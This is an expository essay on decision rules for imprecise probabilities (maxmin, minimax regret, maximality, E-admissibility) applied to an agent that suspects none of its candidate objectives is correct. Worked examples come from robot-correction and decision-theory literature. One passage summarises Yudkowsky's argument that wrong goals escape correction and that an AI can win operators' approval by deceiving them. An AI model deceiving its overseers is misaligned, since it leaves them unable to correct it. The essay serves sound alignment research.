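# Imprecise probabilities and infra-Bayesian decision rules for objectives an agent cannot represent

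## What is left over when none of an agent's candidate objectives is right?

Decision theory usually describes an agent by a probability distribution over possible states of the world and a utility function over outcomes, and it recommends the action with the highest expected utility. Work on imprecise probability replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions, called a credal set, when the evidence does not determine which one is right. An action then has a range of expected values. Infra-Bayesianism, a more recent mathematical framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda on the theory of learning agents, takes a similar approach to agents whose hypotheses leave part of the world undescribed.

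Researchers developed imprecise probability and infra-Bayesian decision theory mainly to handle doubt about facts, but doubt about goals can take a similar form. Some agents infer their utility function from instructions, demonstrations or corrections. Such an agent holds credences over several candidates and may come to suspect that none of them is right. Whether rules for sets of probabilities let that suspicion change what the agent does depends first on how the agent represents the suspicion in its calculations.

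Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a robot arm that carries cups around a home. A person pushes on the arm because she wants the cups closer to the table. The robot can represent several things she might care about, but not distance from the table. They argue that keeping a full probability distribution over objectives does not help, because the robot then weighs which candidate is correct without considering whether any of them is. It therefore treats the push as evidence for whichever candidate fits best, even if none fits well.

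### The term with no value

Let the candidates be utility functions U₁ to Uₙ, and write Uᵢ(a) for the expected value of action a if Uᵢ is the right objective, with uncertainty about the world already averaged out. The agent gives candidate i the credence pᵢ. It holds back a further credence ε for the catch-all, or residual: the hypothesis that none of the objectives it can express is right. The pᵢ therefore sum to 1 − ε. A goal that no candidate expresses is an unrepresentable objective, and M(a) can stand for the value of action a under it ("M" for missing). Expected utility is then

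EU(a) = p₁U₁(a) + … + pₙUₙ(a) + ε·M(a)

Only the last term is a problem, because the catch-all is a negation ("not U₁, and not U₂, and so on") rather than a utility function, and a vast number of functions satisfy it. For any action and any number on the utility scale, some function off the list assigns that number to that action. Averaging over all these functions would require a probability for each, which the agent has no basis for assigning. So M(a) has no defined value, and strictly speaking neither does EU(a).

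A second gap appears when the agent tries to learn. Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in each hypothesis by its likelihood, the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true. The robot of Bobu and colleagues calculates likelihoods by assuming that a person with cost function C makes a given movement with a probability proportional to exp(−βC), where a higher β means that she picks low-cost movements more reliably. The catch-all has no cost function, so this formula cannot give it a likelihood. Suppose that the agent's credence in the catch-all, ε, is 0.1 and that a certain push has probability 0.2 under the represented candidates taken together. After the push, ε would drop to 0 if the push had probability 0 under the catch-all, and rise to about 0.36 if it had probability 1. The agent's model does not determine where in this range ε should fall.

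Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty for which an agent has no grounds to assign a single probability. In the formula above, it affects M and may also affect ε.

Take an agent with three actions and utilities between 0 and 1. Under the represented candidates, averaged by credence if they differ, the actions have these values:

| Action | What the agent does | Value under the represented candidates | Expected utility |
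|---|---|---|---|
| A | pursues the inferred goal hard | 0.9 | 0.9(1 − ε) + ε·M(A) |
| B | pursues it moderately | 0.7 | 0.7(1 − ε) + ε·M(B) |
| C | leaves things as they are and asks | 0.5 | 0.5(1 − ε) + ε·M(C) |

The agent has to assume that the missing objective, like the candidates, is scaled from 0 to 1. Without those bounds, a large enough M(a) could outweigh the rest of the sum, however small ε was. This is a substantive assumption because a function that the agent cannot write down does not come with a unit for comparing it with the others.

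### Dropping the term, levelling it, filling it in

The simplest treatment is to leave out ε·M(a) and divide the remaining credences by 1 − ε so that they sum to 1. A then scores 0.9, B 0.7 and C 0.5, so the agent chooses A, whether ε is 0.01 or 0.99. Such an agent acts as if the truth were one of its hypotheses, an assumption called realizability, even if it does not believe this. Setting ε to zero makes realizability a belief that no evidence can change, because Bayes' rule never raises a credence from zero.

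Another treatment keeps the term but gives M(a) the same value k for every action. An agent that knows nothing about the missing function has no reason to think that it favours A over C or C over A. If the agent therefore treats the actions symmetrically, they all receive the same average (0.5, if it also treats high and low values alike). This constant cancels out of every comparison, so the gap between A and B becomes 0.2(1 − ε). The gap shrinks as the doubt grows but stays positive for any ε below 1, so the agent still takes A. The symmetry is also a fairly strong claim, because it amounts to a single probability judgement about the missing functions, which an agent under Knightian uncertainty is assumed to be unable to make.

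Alternatively, the agent can assign M particular values. Suppose M gives A 0.1, B 0.4 and C 0.8, as it might if the missing objective were some interest that forceful action harms. Then C overtakes A once ε exceeds 4/11, or about 0.36, so the doubt can now change the decision. If A and C exchange values, however, A is best at every ε. The result depends on the values chosen, and an agent that has those values has, at least for these three actions, another candidate utility function, which lengthens its list to n + 1. Adding it may be very sensible, but the agent still suspects that the list is incomplete, with a somewhat smaller ε.

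### Can a catch-all do without a likelihood?

Philosophers of science are familiar with the second gap, the missing likelihood, because a scientist may suspect that nobody has yet thought of the true theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, propose an "open-minded Bayesianism" that adds a catch-all to the explicit hypotheses without giving it any definite number. On their account, standard Bayesianism is the special case in which the catch-all has a prior of zero.

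Their proposal comes in two versions. The "vocal" version writes the catch-all into the equations with placeholder symbols, τ for its prior and x for its likelihood. For an explicit hypothesis H and evidence E, with P₀ for the priors the hypotheses would have if there were no catch-all, the updated credence is

P(H | E) = (1 − τ)·P₀(H)·P(E | H) / [(1 − τ)·Σ P₀(Hⱼ)·P(E | Hⱼ) + τx]

Nobody can evaluate this credence, because τ and x are unspecified, but we can still compute the ratio of two such credences, because the denominator and the factor (1 − τ) appear in both and cancel. The "silent" version reaches the same ratios with less notation by conditioning every statement on the truth being among the explicit hypotheses.

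In the paper's example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that a dish is infected with probability 1% if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20% if it does not. All five tests come back positive. The likelihood of that is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a careless one, so with equal priors she should think carelessness more than three million times as probable as care. She can hold this firmly without any view on how probable carelessness is in absolute terms. She can also see that the result was very unlikely on both hypotheses, which may prompt her to look for a third, such as contaminated test strips, and separate it from the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge a limitation, which is that their norms govern only conditional belief, or what to think on the temporary supposition that the truth is already on the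 list.

For belief that may well be enough. For action it is not, and the reason is that the cancellation no longer works. A comparison of two explicit hypotheses leaves the catch-all out of account, but a comparison of two actions runs through every hypothesis, the catch-all included:

EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.2(1 − ε) + ε·[M(A) − M(B)]

A silent agent decides as if its list were complete, so it drops the term and chooses A. A vocal agent keeps the term and is left with an expression it cannot evaluate. Wenmackers and Romeijn set out to give a theory of scientific confirmation, so this is not a fault in their theory, but it means the theory does not determine what a vocal agent should choose.

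Chloé de Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the catch-all is not peculiar, because orthodox Bayesianism already contains catch-alls and needs no special kind with an indefinite probability. Her argument starts from the fact that orthodox credences attach to a system of propositions that includes the negation of each of its members. Someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems must therefore also have a credence in its being neither, unless those two exhaust the possibilities. Nothing within the system distinguishes a catch-all like "neither" from any other proposition.

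In her second step, De Canson argues that we can sometimes judge how probable a hypothesis is without being able to say what it contains. Someone given a wrapped book by a friend who loves experimental literature has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems, even without being able to name the genre. A physicist can be confident that current theories are false because so many earlier ones have been discarded. Conversely, many explicit hypotheses are hard to assign a probability to. De Canson does add in her notes that imprecise treatments of the catch-all deserve exploring, particularly by those who already use sets of probabilities when evidence is thin.

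This seems right about ε. If people have corrected an agent's inferred goals nine times out of ten, the agent has a strong reason to make ε large, even if it doesn't know what the next correction will be. It may even have a rough likelihood for the catch-all, since one would expect corrections if the goal were wrong. But the argument concerns credences, and the first gap in the agent's calculation, the undefined M(a), is a utility. The recipient can be nearly certain that the book is neither a novel nor poetry and still have no idea whether she will enjoy it.

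### A utility for the unknown

*Awareness of Unawareness*, by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2014), assigns a utility to something the agent cannot describe. The decision maker knows a list of possible consequences and adds one more, x, which means "none of the above". If her preferences meet a few conditions, they yield an expected utility formula with an extra number, the utility of x, which expresses her attitude to the unknown. Between two people whose tastes are otherwise the same, a higher utility of x indicates more excitement about the unknown, and a lower one indicates more fear.

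Their example is a choice between two medications for the same complaint. One has been used for years without side effects. The other is newly approved and did better in trials, but might do something nobody has foreseen. For illustration, success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old drug succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise fails. The new one succeeds with probability 0.65, fails with probability 0.15, and leads to the catch-all outcome x with probability 0.2. The old drug's expected utility is 0.7 and the new one's is 0.65 plus 0.2 times the utility of x, so the patient should take the new drug if she values x at more than 0.25. Here the catch-all does affect the decision, and an observer can even detect its influence in some cases. If a patient would rather bet on the new drug succeeding than on the old one succeeding, but still takes the old one, she must be considering outcomes that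 aren't on the list.

Can the agent with a missing objective borrow this number? Probably not.

The difficulty is that in the medication example the utility of x is the same for both drugs and the probability of reaching x differs, whereas in the formula for EU(a) the weight ε is the same for A, B and C and the value M(a) differs. Replacing M(a) with a single number brings back the constant that cancels. Karni and Vierø also give the patient settled tastes over known outcomes and leave some outcomes unknown, but the agent here may foresee exactly what A will bring about and not know what that is worth.

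It is also unclear where the agent would get the number. Karni and Vierø recover it from preferences that the decision maker already has, including preferences over acts that deliver "whatever turns up" only when something new does turn up. (They exclude an act that delivers x for certain, because nobody could settle such a bet if nothing new appeared.) An agent that is still inferring its goals has no such preferences to use.

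### Undescribed worlds and undescribed goals

Much of the literature on missing hypotheses concerns the environment and takes the goal as given. For example, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay on infra-Bayesianism, considers an agent that assumes a coin has some fixed bias and predicts its flips with Laplace's rule. The rule puts the probability of heads at (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). If the flips alternate between heads and tails, none of the agent's hypotheses is true, but its forecast settles near one half, which is tolerable. If they come as one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast never settles. After seven flips, five of them heads, the rule gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next eight flips are all tails.

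The agent in this example has no hypothesis that fits, but anyone can see from its record of failed predictions that something is wrong. An objective that none of the agent's candidates describes may leave no such record. Suppose the agent takes A, and A has exactly the effects the agent predicted. If the right objective gives A a value of 0.1, the agent cannot learn this from its forecasts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in general terms in *AGI Ruin* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons for pessimism about advanced AI. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions", he writes, whereas many different utility functions can agree on every case tested so far and differ on later ones. He adds that human operators' approval is not a reliable check either, since an action can earn it by deceiving them. His argument is about training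 processes and relies on an analogy with human evolution, so it is not a measured result. The contrast between beliefs and goals is also a matter of degree. Even an agent with the true environment among its hypotheses may learn only about the course of action it follows and keep false beliefs about the others, and people do push back against wrong goals, as the woman with the cups does.

An agent interprets a person's push through a model of how people behave, so it can mistake evidence of a missing objective for human error. Bobu and colleagues have their robot infer β together with the objective. When no candidate explains what the person does, the estimate of β falls for all of them, and the robot takes this as a sign that its list is inadequate. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of the work, reports a user study in which a robot arm did less unintended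 learning when it learned less from corrections that its hypotheses could not explain. Suspicion about the list can therefore change the robot's behaviour, at least by making it slower to revise its goal.

The method does this without a likelihood for the catch-all by using randomness as a stand-in. At β = 0, the formula makes every movement equally probable, whatever the person wants. The method may therefore fail to distinguish a person with an unrepresented goal from a person with a clumsy hand, which Bobu and colleagues name as the more fundamental limit of their approach. They expect this problem to get worse as the hypothesis space becomes more expressive, because a richer list will nearly always contain a candidate that fits a single push tolerably well. Their remedy is to collect much more human input, until no single candidate can account for all of it. Even then, the robot learns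 only that its candidates are wrong, and M(A), M(B) and M(C) are still unknown.

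## What is a credal set, and which rules choose with one?

Imprecise probability starts from a milder form of the problem with M(a), in which a person can list the possible states of the world but cannot say exactly how probable each one is. Her credal set contains every probability distribution that her evidence allows. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. When evidence arrives, members who gave it probability zero drop out, and the rest update by Bayes' rule.

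Let K be a credal set and f a gamble, meaning an option whose payoff in utility depends on the state of the world. Each distribution p in K gives f an expected value Eₚ(f). The lower expectation L(f) is the smallest of these values and the upper expectation H(f) is the largest:

L(f) = min Eₚ(f) over all p in K

H(f) = max Eₚ(f) over all p in K

Suppose a person knows only that a coin lands heads with probability between 0.28 and 0.70. A bet that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails then has a lower expectation of 1.12 and an upper expectation of 2.80.

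A common way to build a credal set is ε-contamination, which gives weight 1 − ε to a fixed distribution P and weight ε to any distribution Q at all:

K = {(1 − ε)P + εQ : Q is any distribution}

The worst Q puts all its weight on the state in which f pays least, so L(f) = (1 − ε)·E_P(f) + ε·(lowest payoff of f). If P treats the coin as fair and ε is 0.2, the probability of heads ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and the lower expectation of the same bet is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. The model suits someone who mostly trusts one estimate and has no view about what is true if that estimate is wrong. An agent with credence ε in a catch-all is in roughly this position.

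### Balanced evidence and missing evidence

The standard argument for credal sets comes from thought experiments that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) uses one with two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Offered $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns, many people don't care which colour they bet on but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single probability distribution fits this pattern, because indifference between the colours in urn B gives each a probability of one half, which makes a bet on urn B as good as a bet on urn A.

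There is ample, evenly balanced evidence about urn A and almost none about urn B. Assigning a probability of 0.5 in both cases hides this difference in the amount of evidence. Credal sets can represent it, with the single value 0.5 for urn A and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for urn B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a version with one urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities r, b and y for the colours fits both preferences, because the first requires r > b and the second requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. Suppose instead that the probability of red is 1/3 and that of blue can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, with yellow taking the rest. For bets that pay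 1, the lower expectations are then 1/3 on red, 0 on blue, 2/3 on "blue or yellow" and 1/3 on "red or yellow", so someone who ranks bets by their lower expectations will have both preferences.

The urn is not decisive evidence about how people think. Some experiments have found the pattern less often than economists once supposed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whose reply the encyclopedia summarises, suggest that people suspect the person offering the bet has an advantage over them, which a model with precise probabilities can accommodate. The better argument for imprecise probabilities is normative. The philosopher Mark Kaplan holds that a person who adopts an exact probability on thin evidence is not giving the evidence its due, however good she is at calculation and introspection.

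Isaac Levi, one of the philosophers who developed the theory, distinguished having a definite degree of belief that one can't identify by introspection from having no definite degree of belief at all. He thought the second case was the interesting one, and the statistician Peter Walley similarly distinguished it from ignorance of some correct probability. Katie Steele has pointed out that the distinction matters for Ellsberg's choices. If someone making those choices had a definite but hidden probability, the choices would maximise expected utility under some member of the set, but they don't under any member.

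Walley's own theory, from 1991, starts from the prices at which a person would buy or sell a gamble. Bruno de Finetti had assumed that she has one fair price for each gamble, at which she would do either. Walley, building on work by Cedric Smith, allowed her highest buying price to be lower than her lowest selling price. With the coin above, she would buy the heads bet for anything under 1.12, sell it for anything over 2.80, and do neither in between.

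The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* gives the conditions for a coherent set of buying prices. The price of a gamble is at least its lowest payoff, the price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices, and multiplying the payoffs by a positive number multiplies the price by the same number. Prices meet these conditions exactly when they are the lower expectations of some set of probability distributions. A credal set can therefore summarise how someone is prepared to bet, and she need not hold each distribution in it as a separate opinion. Different sets can give the same prices. For example, the set containing only the two distributions that give heads probabilities of 0.28 and 0.70 has the same lower expectations as the whole interval between them.

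### Six rules

The rule "choose the option with the highest expected value" becomes several rules when a set of distributions replaces a single one, because each distribution in the set can give an option a different expected value. In the table, a is the option under consideration and b is any other available option.

| Rule | When it permits option a |
|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility (Gamma-maximin) | no b has a higher L(b) than L(a) |
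| Hurwicz rule | no b has a higher value of αL + (1 − α)H, for a fixed α from 0 to 1 |
| Minimax regret | no b has a smaller largest regret, where the regret of a under p is the best expected value available under p minus Eₚ(a) |
| Interval dominance | no b has L(b) > H(a) |
| Maximality | no b has Eₚ(b) > Eₚ(a) for every p in K |
| E-admissibility | at least one p in K gives Eₚ(a) ≥ Eₚ(b) for every b |

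Maxmin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret give every option a number, so they always rank the options, though ties can occur. The α in the Hurwicz rule measures pessimism. At α = 1 the rule is maxmin, and at α = 0 it uses only the best case. The choice of α depends on temperament or policy, not on the evidence.

Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility eliminate options but may leave several. Interval dominance rejects a if the worst case for b is better than the best case for a, even if these arise under different distributions. Maximality compares the two options under one distribution at a time and rejects a if b does better under every p, which is equivalent to L(b − a) > 0. In Walley's terms, the agent would pay something to swap a for b. E-admissibility, which goes back to I. J. Good and Levi, is more demanding. It requires a single distribution under which an option matches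 or beats every rival, while maximality allows a different distribution for each rival.

Two options that survive elimination are not necessarily tied. If the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, maximality permits either a bet of 4 on heads or a bet of 4 on tails. An agent who was indifferent between them would prefer whichever bet had 0.01 added to its payoffs, but maximality still permits both after the addition. Kaplan describes this as the difference between judging two things equally good and being undecided about them.

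### One coin, six gambles

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares all the rules except the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret on six gambles on this coin. The results for those two can be calculated from the same payoffs. Expectations and regrets in the table are rounded to two decimal places.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Largest regret |
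|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.95 |

An agent that insisted on a single probability of heads would base its choice on a number for which it had no evidence. It would take gamble 2 if the number was below 0.4, gamble 3 if it was between 0.4 and 2/3, and gamble 1 if it was above 2/3.

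Maxmin selects gamble 5, which pays 2.35 whatever happens. The Hurwicz rule selects gamble 5 if α is above 5/6, gamble 3 if α is between 1/7 and 5/6, and gamble 2 if α is below 1/7. Minimax regret also selects gamble 5, narrowly ahead of gamble 3, but its ranking depends on which other gambles are available. Removing gamble 2, which the agent was not going to take, lowers the largest regret of gamble 3 to 0.10 but that of gamble 5 only to 0.45, so the rule switches to gamble 3.

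Interval dominance rejects only gamble 4, whose upper expectation of 2.30 is below the 2.35 that gamble 5 guarantees. Maximality also rejects gamble 6, because gamble 1 has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. E-admissibility permits only gambles 1, 2 and 3. It also rejects gamble 5, because gamble 2 has a higher expected value when the probability of heads is below 0.4, and gamble 3 does when it is 0.4 or above.

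So E-admissibility rules out the option that maxmin selects. Troffaes gives a reason to side with E-admissibility. An agent that takes gamble 2 with probability 20% and gamble 3 with probability 80% has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is better than 2.35. This mixture is available only if the agent can randomise. If it can, the mixture has the highest lower expectation, so maxmin selects it too and the conflict disappears. Maximality and E-admissibility also coincide when every mixture of the options is available.

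Some of these relations hold generally. Troffaes proves that, once we discard every option for which another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, every E-admissible option is maximal and every maximal option survives interval dominance. A maxmin choice is always maximal but need not be E-admissible, as with gamble 5.

The rules also give different results when the agent knows little. If the agent knew nothing about the coin, so that heads could have any probability from 0 to 1, maximality would permit all six gambles, while maxmin would still select gamble 5. Under the three elimination rules, shrinking the credal set never lengthens the list of permitted options, so a long list is a sign that the agent knows little. Maxmin usually selects a single option regardless of how much the agent knows.

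*Decisions*, a set of teaching slides (Troffaes 2024), gives another example of why convexity matters. A company expects demand to rise with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. New machinery would earn 440 (in thousands of pounds) if demand rises and 260 if it does not. Overtime would earn 420 or 300, and doing nothing earns 370. At a probability of 0.5, the expected profits from machinery, overtime and doing nothing are 350, 360 and 370. At 0.8 they are 404, 396 and 370, so overtime is not the best option at either endpoint. But at 0.65 they are 377, 378 and 370, and overtime is slightly ahead. Overtime is therefore E-admissible for the whole interval but not for the two endpoints alone, even though both sets give the same lower expectations. Someone who knew only the manager's buying prices could not tell whether overtime was E-admissible without assuming the set is convex.

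Here maxmin and minimax regret select different options even when every option is available. Maxmin selects doing nothing, which has the highest guaranteed figure, 370. Minimax regret selects overtime, which can fall short of the best option by at most 10, compared with 20 for machinery and 34 for doing nothing.

### From preferences to a set

So far we have taken the credal set as given and applied a rule to it. In a 1989 journal article, Gilboa and Schmeidler instead start with a person's preferences between acts and ask what conditions those preferences must meet for her to count as a maxmin agent with some credal set. An act assigns a lottery with known odds to each state of the world. Two acts can be mixed state by state. For example, a half-and-half mixture of f and g gives, in each state, an even chance of what f would give and what g would give.

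Standard expected utility theory relies on the independence axiom, which requires a person who prefers act f to act g to also prefer a mixture of f with any third act h to the same mixture of g with h. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) shows how this can fail with two states about which a person knows nothing. Act f pays 1 in state one and 0 in state two, and g does the reverse. By symmetry, she is indifferent between them. Mixing f half-and-half with itself leaves it unchanged, but mixing g half-and-half with f produces an act worth ½ in both states. Independence requires her to remain indifferent, but it is hard to call her unreasonable for preferring the mixture with g, which protects her from her uncertainty about the state.

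Gilboa and Schmeidler put two weaker conditions in place of independence:

- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing f and g with the same act h never changes the preference between them, provided that h is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state. A constant act can't hedge against anything.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If a person is indifferent between f and g, she likes any mixture of the two at least as much as either.

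They keep the usual requirements that preferences be complete, transitive and continuous, and that an act at least as good in every state be at least as good overall. Preferences meet all these conditions if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed convex set C of probability distributions such that the person weakly prefers f to g exactly when

min over p in C of Eₚ[u(f)] ≥ min over p in C of Eₚ[u(g)]

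As long as she is not indifferent between everything, C is unique, and u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The proof constructs C from the agent's preferences. It gives each act the value of the constant act that the agent likes equally. Certainty-independence makes these values scale with the payoffs and shift by any constant added to them, and uncertainty aversion makes the value of a sum at least the sum of the values. These properties are in effect the coherence conditions on Walley's buying prices. Gilboa and Schmeidler then use a separation theorem from convex geometry to find, for each act, a probability distribution under which its expected utility equals its value and every other act's expected utility is at least that other act's value. C is the smallest closed convex set containing these distributions.

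Uniqueness in the theorem means that only one set fits the person's preferences if she is using the maxmin rule. Another rule with another set may fit them equally well, so C may not be what she believes. For example, an agent who believes that the coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and who uses the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.75, values every gamble on the coin the same as a maxmin agent whose interval runs from 0.385 to 0.595. Both value gamble 3 at 2.385 and would choose it from the six. An observer who sees only their choices among bets on the coin therefore cannot tell that their beliefs and degrees of pessimism differ.

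Gilboa and colleagues use two preference relations to separate a person's evidence from her attitude to uncertainty. The first contains only preferences she could convince others to share. It ranks act f above act g only if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in a set C\*. The second describes what she chooses when she must, and it follows maxmin with a set C. If her choices never contradict the preferences she can justify, C must lie inside C\*, but it may be smaller. The two sets coincide only if she also satisfies a condition called Caution, which requires her to choose a constant act unless she can justify the claim that the uncertain alternative is at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues describe this as a much more demanding assumption. The set that an observer recovers from someone's choices may therefore reflect her attitude to uncertainty as well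 as her evidence.

Gilboa and Schmeidler allow two readings of C. It can extend the Bayesian's prior from a single distribution to a set. It can also be the set of distributions that a statistical problem does not rule out, in which case their axioms support the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of minimising the greatest expected loss.

### Sets of utility functions

An agent can also take the minimum expected utility over a set of things other than probability distributions. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over states, of probability times utility, so it is linear in the probabilities for a fixed utility function and linear in the utilities for a fixed distribution. An agent that is sure of the facts but unsure of its goal can fix the distribution and take the minimum over a set of utility functions. An agent that is unsure of both can take the minimum over pairs of a distribution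 and a utility function. Maximality also works with pairs, and the agent then rejects an option only if some single alternative does better under every pair.

Suppose "heads" and "tails" in the table name two candidate goals instead of two coin outcomes, and the weight on the heads goal lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Every figure stays the same and maxmin still selects gamble 5, but the reasons for accepting that choice do not apply as easily to goals as to coin outcomes.

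One reason is that the payoffs of a bet on a coin share a unit. Troffaes assumes a fixed scale of utility that does not depend on the state, which is reasonable when the same person collects the winnings whichever way the coin lands. Two goals have no common unit unless somebody supplies one. Doubling every number in the tails column doesn't change the ranking of the gambles under the tails goal, but it changes maxmin's choice from gamble 5 to gamble 3.

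The representation theorem does not help with this, because it yields a set of probabilities but only one utility function. In their later paper, Gilboa and colleagues explicitly assume that a person can always rank constant acts, so no gaps in her preferences come from uncertainty about what she likes. They note that incomplete tastes would also produce gaps, and refer to other models in which tastes and beliefs are both incomplete. An agent unsure of its goal may be unable to rank even two outcomes it could bring about for certain.

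One could try to recover the theorem by treating "which goal is right" as the unknown state, but this requires a common scale for the goals. Certainty-independence and the appeal of hedging both depend on constant acts, which here would have to be equally good whichever goal was right. Saying that an outcome is worth 2.35 by both goals' standards already puts them on one scale. Even with a common scale, the agent needs a reason to focus on the goal that an action serves worst. Ellsberg's urn provides a reason for caution about unknown frequencies. With goals, the natural motive is perhaps closer to fairness, a wish that no seriously plausible goal be served very badly.

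## What follows if nothing is known about the missing objective?

An agent that knows nothing about its missing objective has no grounds for ruling out any utility function on the agreed scale from 0 to 1, so its set of possible missing objectives is called vacuous. If the problem of a common unit has been settled and A, B and C lead to entirely different outcomes, each M(a) can take any value from 0 to 1, whatever the other two are. Let U(a) be the value of action a under the represented candidates. The expected utility of a then ranges from (1 − ε)U(a), if the missing objective gives it 0, to (1 − ε)U(a) + ε, if the missing objective gives it 1.

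| Action | Range at ε = 0.1 | Range at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.63 to 0.93 |
| B | 0.63 to 0.73 | 0.49 to 0.79 |
| C | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

### The same worst case for every action

Maxmin picks the action whose range has the highest lower end. At ε = 0.1 the lower ends are 0.81, 0.63 and 0.45, so the agent takes A. Each lower end is the original value multiplied by 1 − ε, and multiplying by the same positive factor preserves their order. An agent that is 90% sure that all its candidates are wrong scores A at 0.09, B at 0.07 and C at 0.05, so it still takes A and pursues the inferred goal hard. The preference for A disappears only at ε = 1, where every action scores 0.

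This happens, despite the rule's reputation for caution, because the vacuous set contains the function that is 0 everywhere. That function is the worst case for A, B and C alike. If it were the right objective, nothing the agent did would matter, so planning for it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. The choice therefore depends only on the represented candidates.

The contaminated coin in the previous section is a different case because the bets on it have different lowest payoffs. If the agent's trusted estimate is a fair coin, maxmin picks gamble 3 (which pays 3 or 2) for small ε and switches to gamble 5 (which pays 2.35 either way) once ε exceeds 0.3. Pessimism favours the safe bet because the agent knows what each bet pays in each state and is unsure only which state will occur. With a missing objective, the agent does not know the payoffs, so it cannot tell which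 action is safe.

Adding some optimism doesn't change the ranking. With pessimism α, an action's Hurwicz score is (1 − ε)U(a) + (1 − α)ε, and the second term is again the same for every action. At ε = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the scores are 0.78, 0.64 and 0.50. The ranking also stays the same if the agent can say only that ε lies between 0.05 and 0.25, because maxmin then uses 0.25 for all three actions.

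### Regret and the case for mixing

Minimax regret ranks actions by their largest possible shortfall from the best available action, so a function under which nothing matters has no special importance. At ε = 0.3, A's regret is largest under the function that gives A 0 and B 1. B is then worth 0.79 and A 0.63, a regret of 0.16. B's regret is largest under the function that gives B 0 and A 1, where it is 0.93 − 0.49 = 0.44. C's largest regret is 0.58. Among single actions, A again comes first and C last, and the order is the same at every ε below 1.

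Randomising improves on all three. Suppose the agent takes B with probability 4/15 and A otherwise. If the missing objective is the one that favours B, the agent's regret is 0.16 when it takes A and zero when it takes B, so its expected regret is 0.16 × 11/15, or about 0.117. If the missing objective favours A, the expected regret is 0.44 × 4/15, which is also about 0.117. No other mixture does better. The calculation assumes that the missing objective does not depend on the outcome of the random draw.

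Doubt about the goal therefore changes the behaviour of an agent that minimises regret once ε exceeds 1/6. Below that, A is best under every function in the set, so choosing it carries no regret. The change is not a move towards caution, since B enters the mixture because it has the second-highest value under the represented candidates, not because it is the moderate option. C enters only when ε exceeds 3/8. As ε approaches 1, the probabilities of the three options approach equality, and forceful pursuit of the inferred goal becomes as likely as asking.

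### Rejecting less and less

Maximality rejects B only if a single alternative does better under every function in the set. A's advantage over B is smallest when the missing objective gives A 0 and B 1. It is then 0.2(1 − ε) − ε, which is positive only if ε is below 1/6. A's smallest advantage over C is 0.4(1 − ε) − ε, which is positive only if ε is below 2/7, or about 0.29.

| Credence in the catch-all | Actions that maximality permits |
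|---|---|
| ε below 1/6 | A |
| ε from 1/6 to just below 2/7 | A and B |
| ε of 2/7 or more | A, B and C |

E-admissibility gives the same table. For any action, some function in the vacuous set assigns 1 to that action and 0 to both its rivals, so an action that can beat each rival separately can beat both under the same function. Interval dominance also gives this table, because one action's worst case and another's best case occur under the same function. The differences between these rules mattered for the six gambles, but they disappear when the agent knows nothing about the missing objective.

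If one action leads another by Δ under the represented candidates, the agent can reject the second only while ε is below Δ/(1 + Δ). Even for a lead of 1, the largest the scale allows, this threshold is 1/2. Overlapping outcomes can raise the threshold for smaller leads. If A and B produce the same outcomes 60% of the time, no function can separate them by more than 0.4, and the threshold for rejecting B rises from 1/6 to 1/3. But no amount of overlap raises it above 1/2, because the vacuous set also contains 1 − U, the exact reverse of the inferred objective. An agent therefore cannot reject any action if it thinks its candidates are at least as likely to be all wrong as not.

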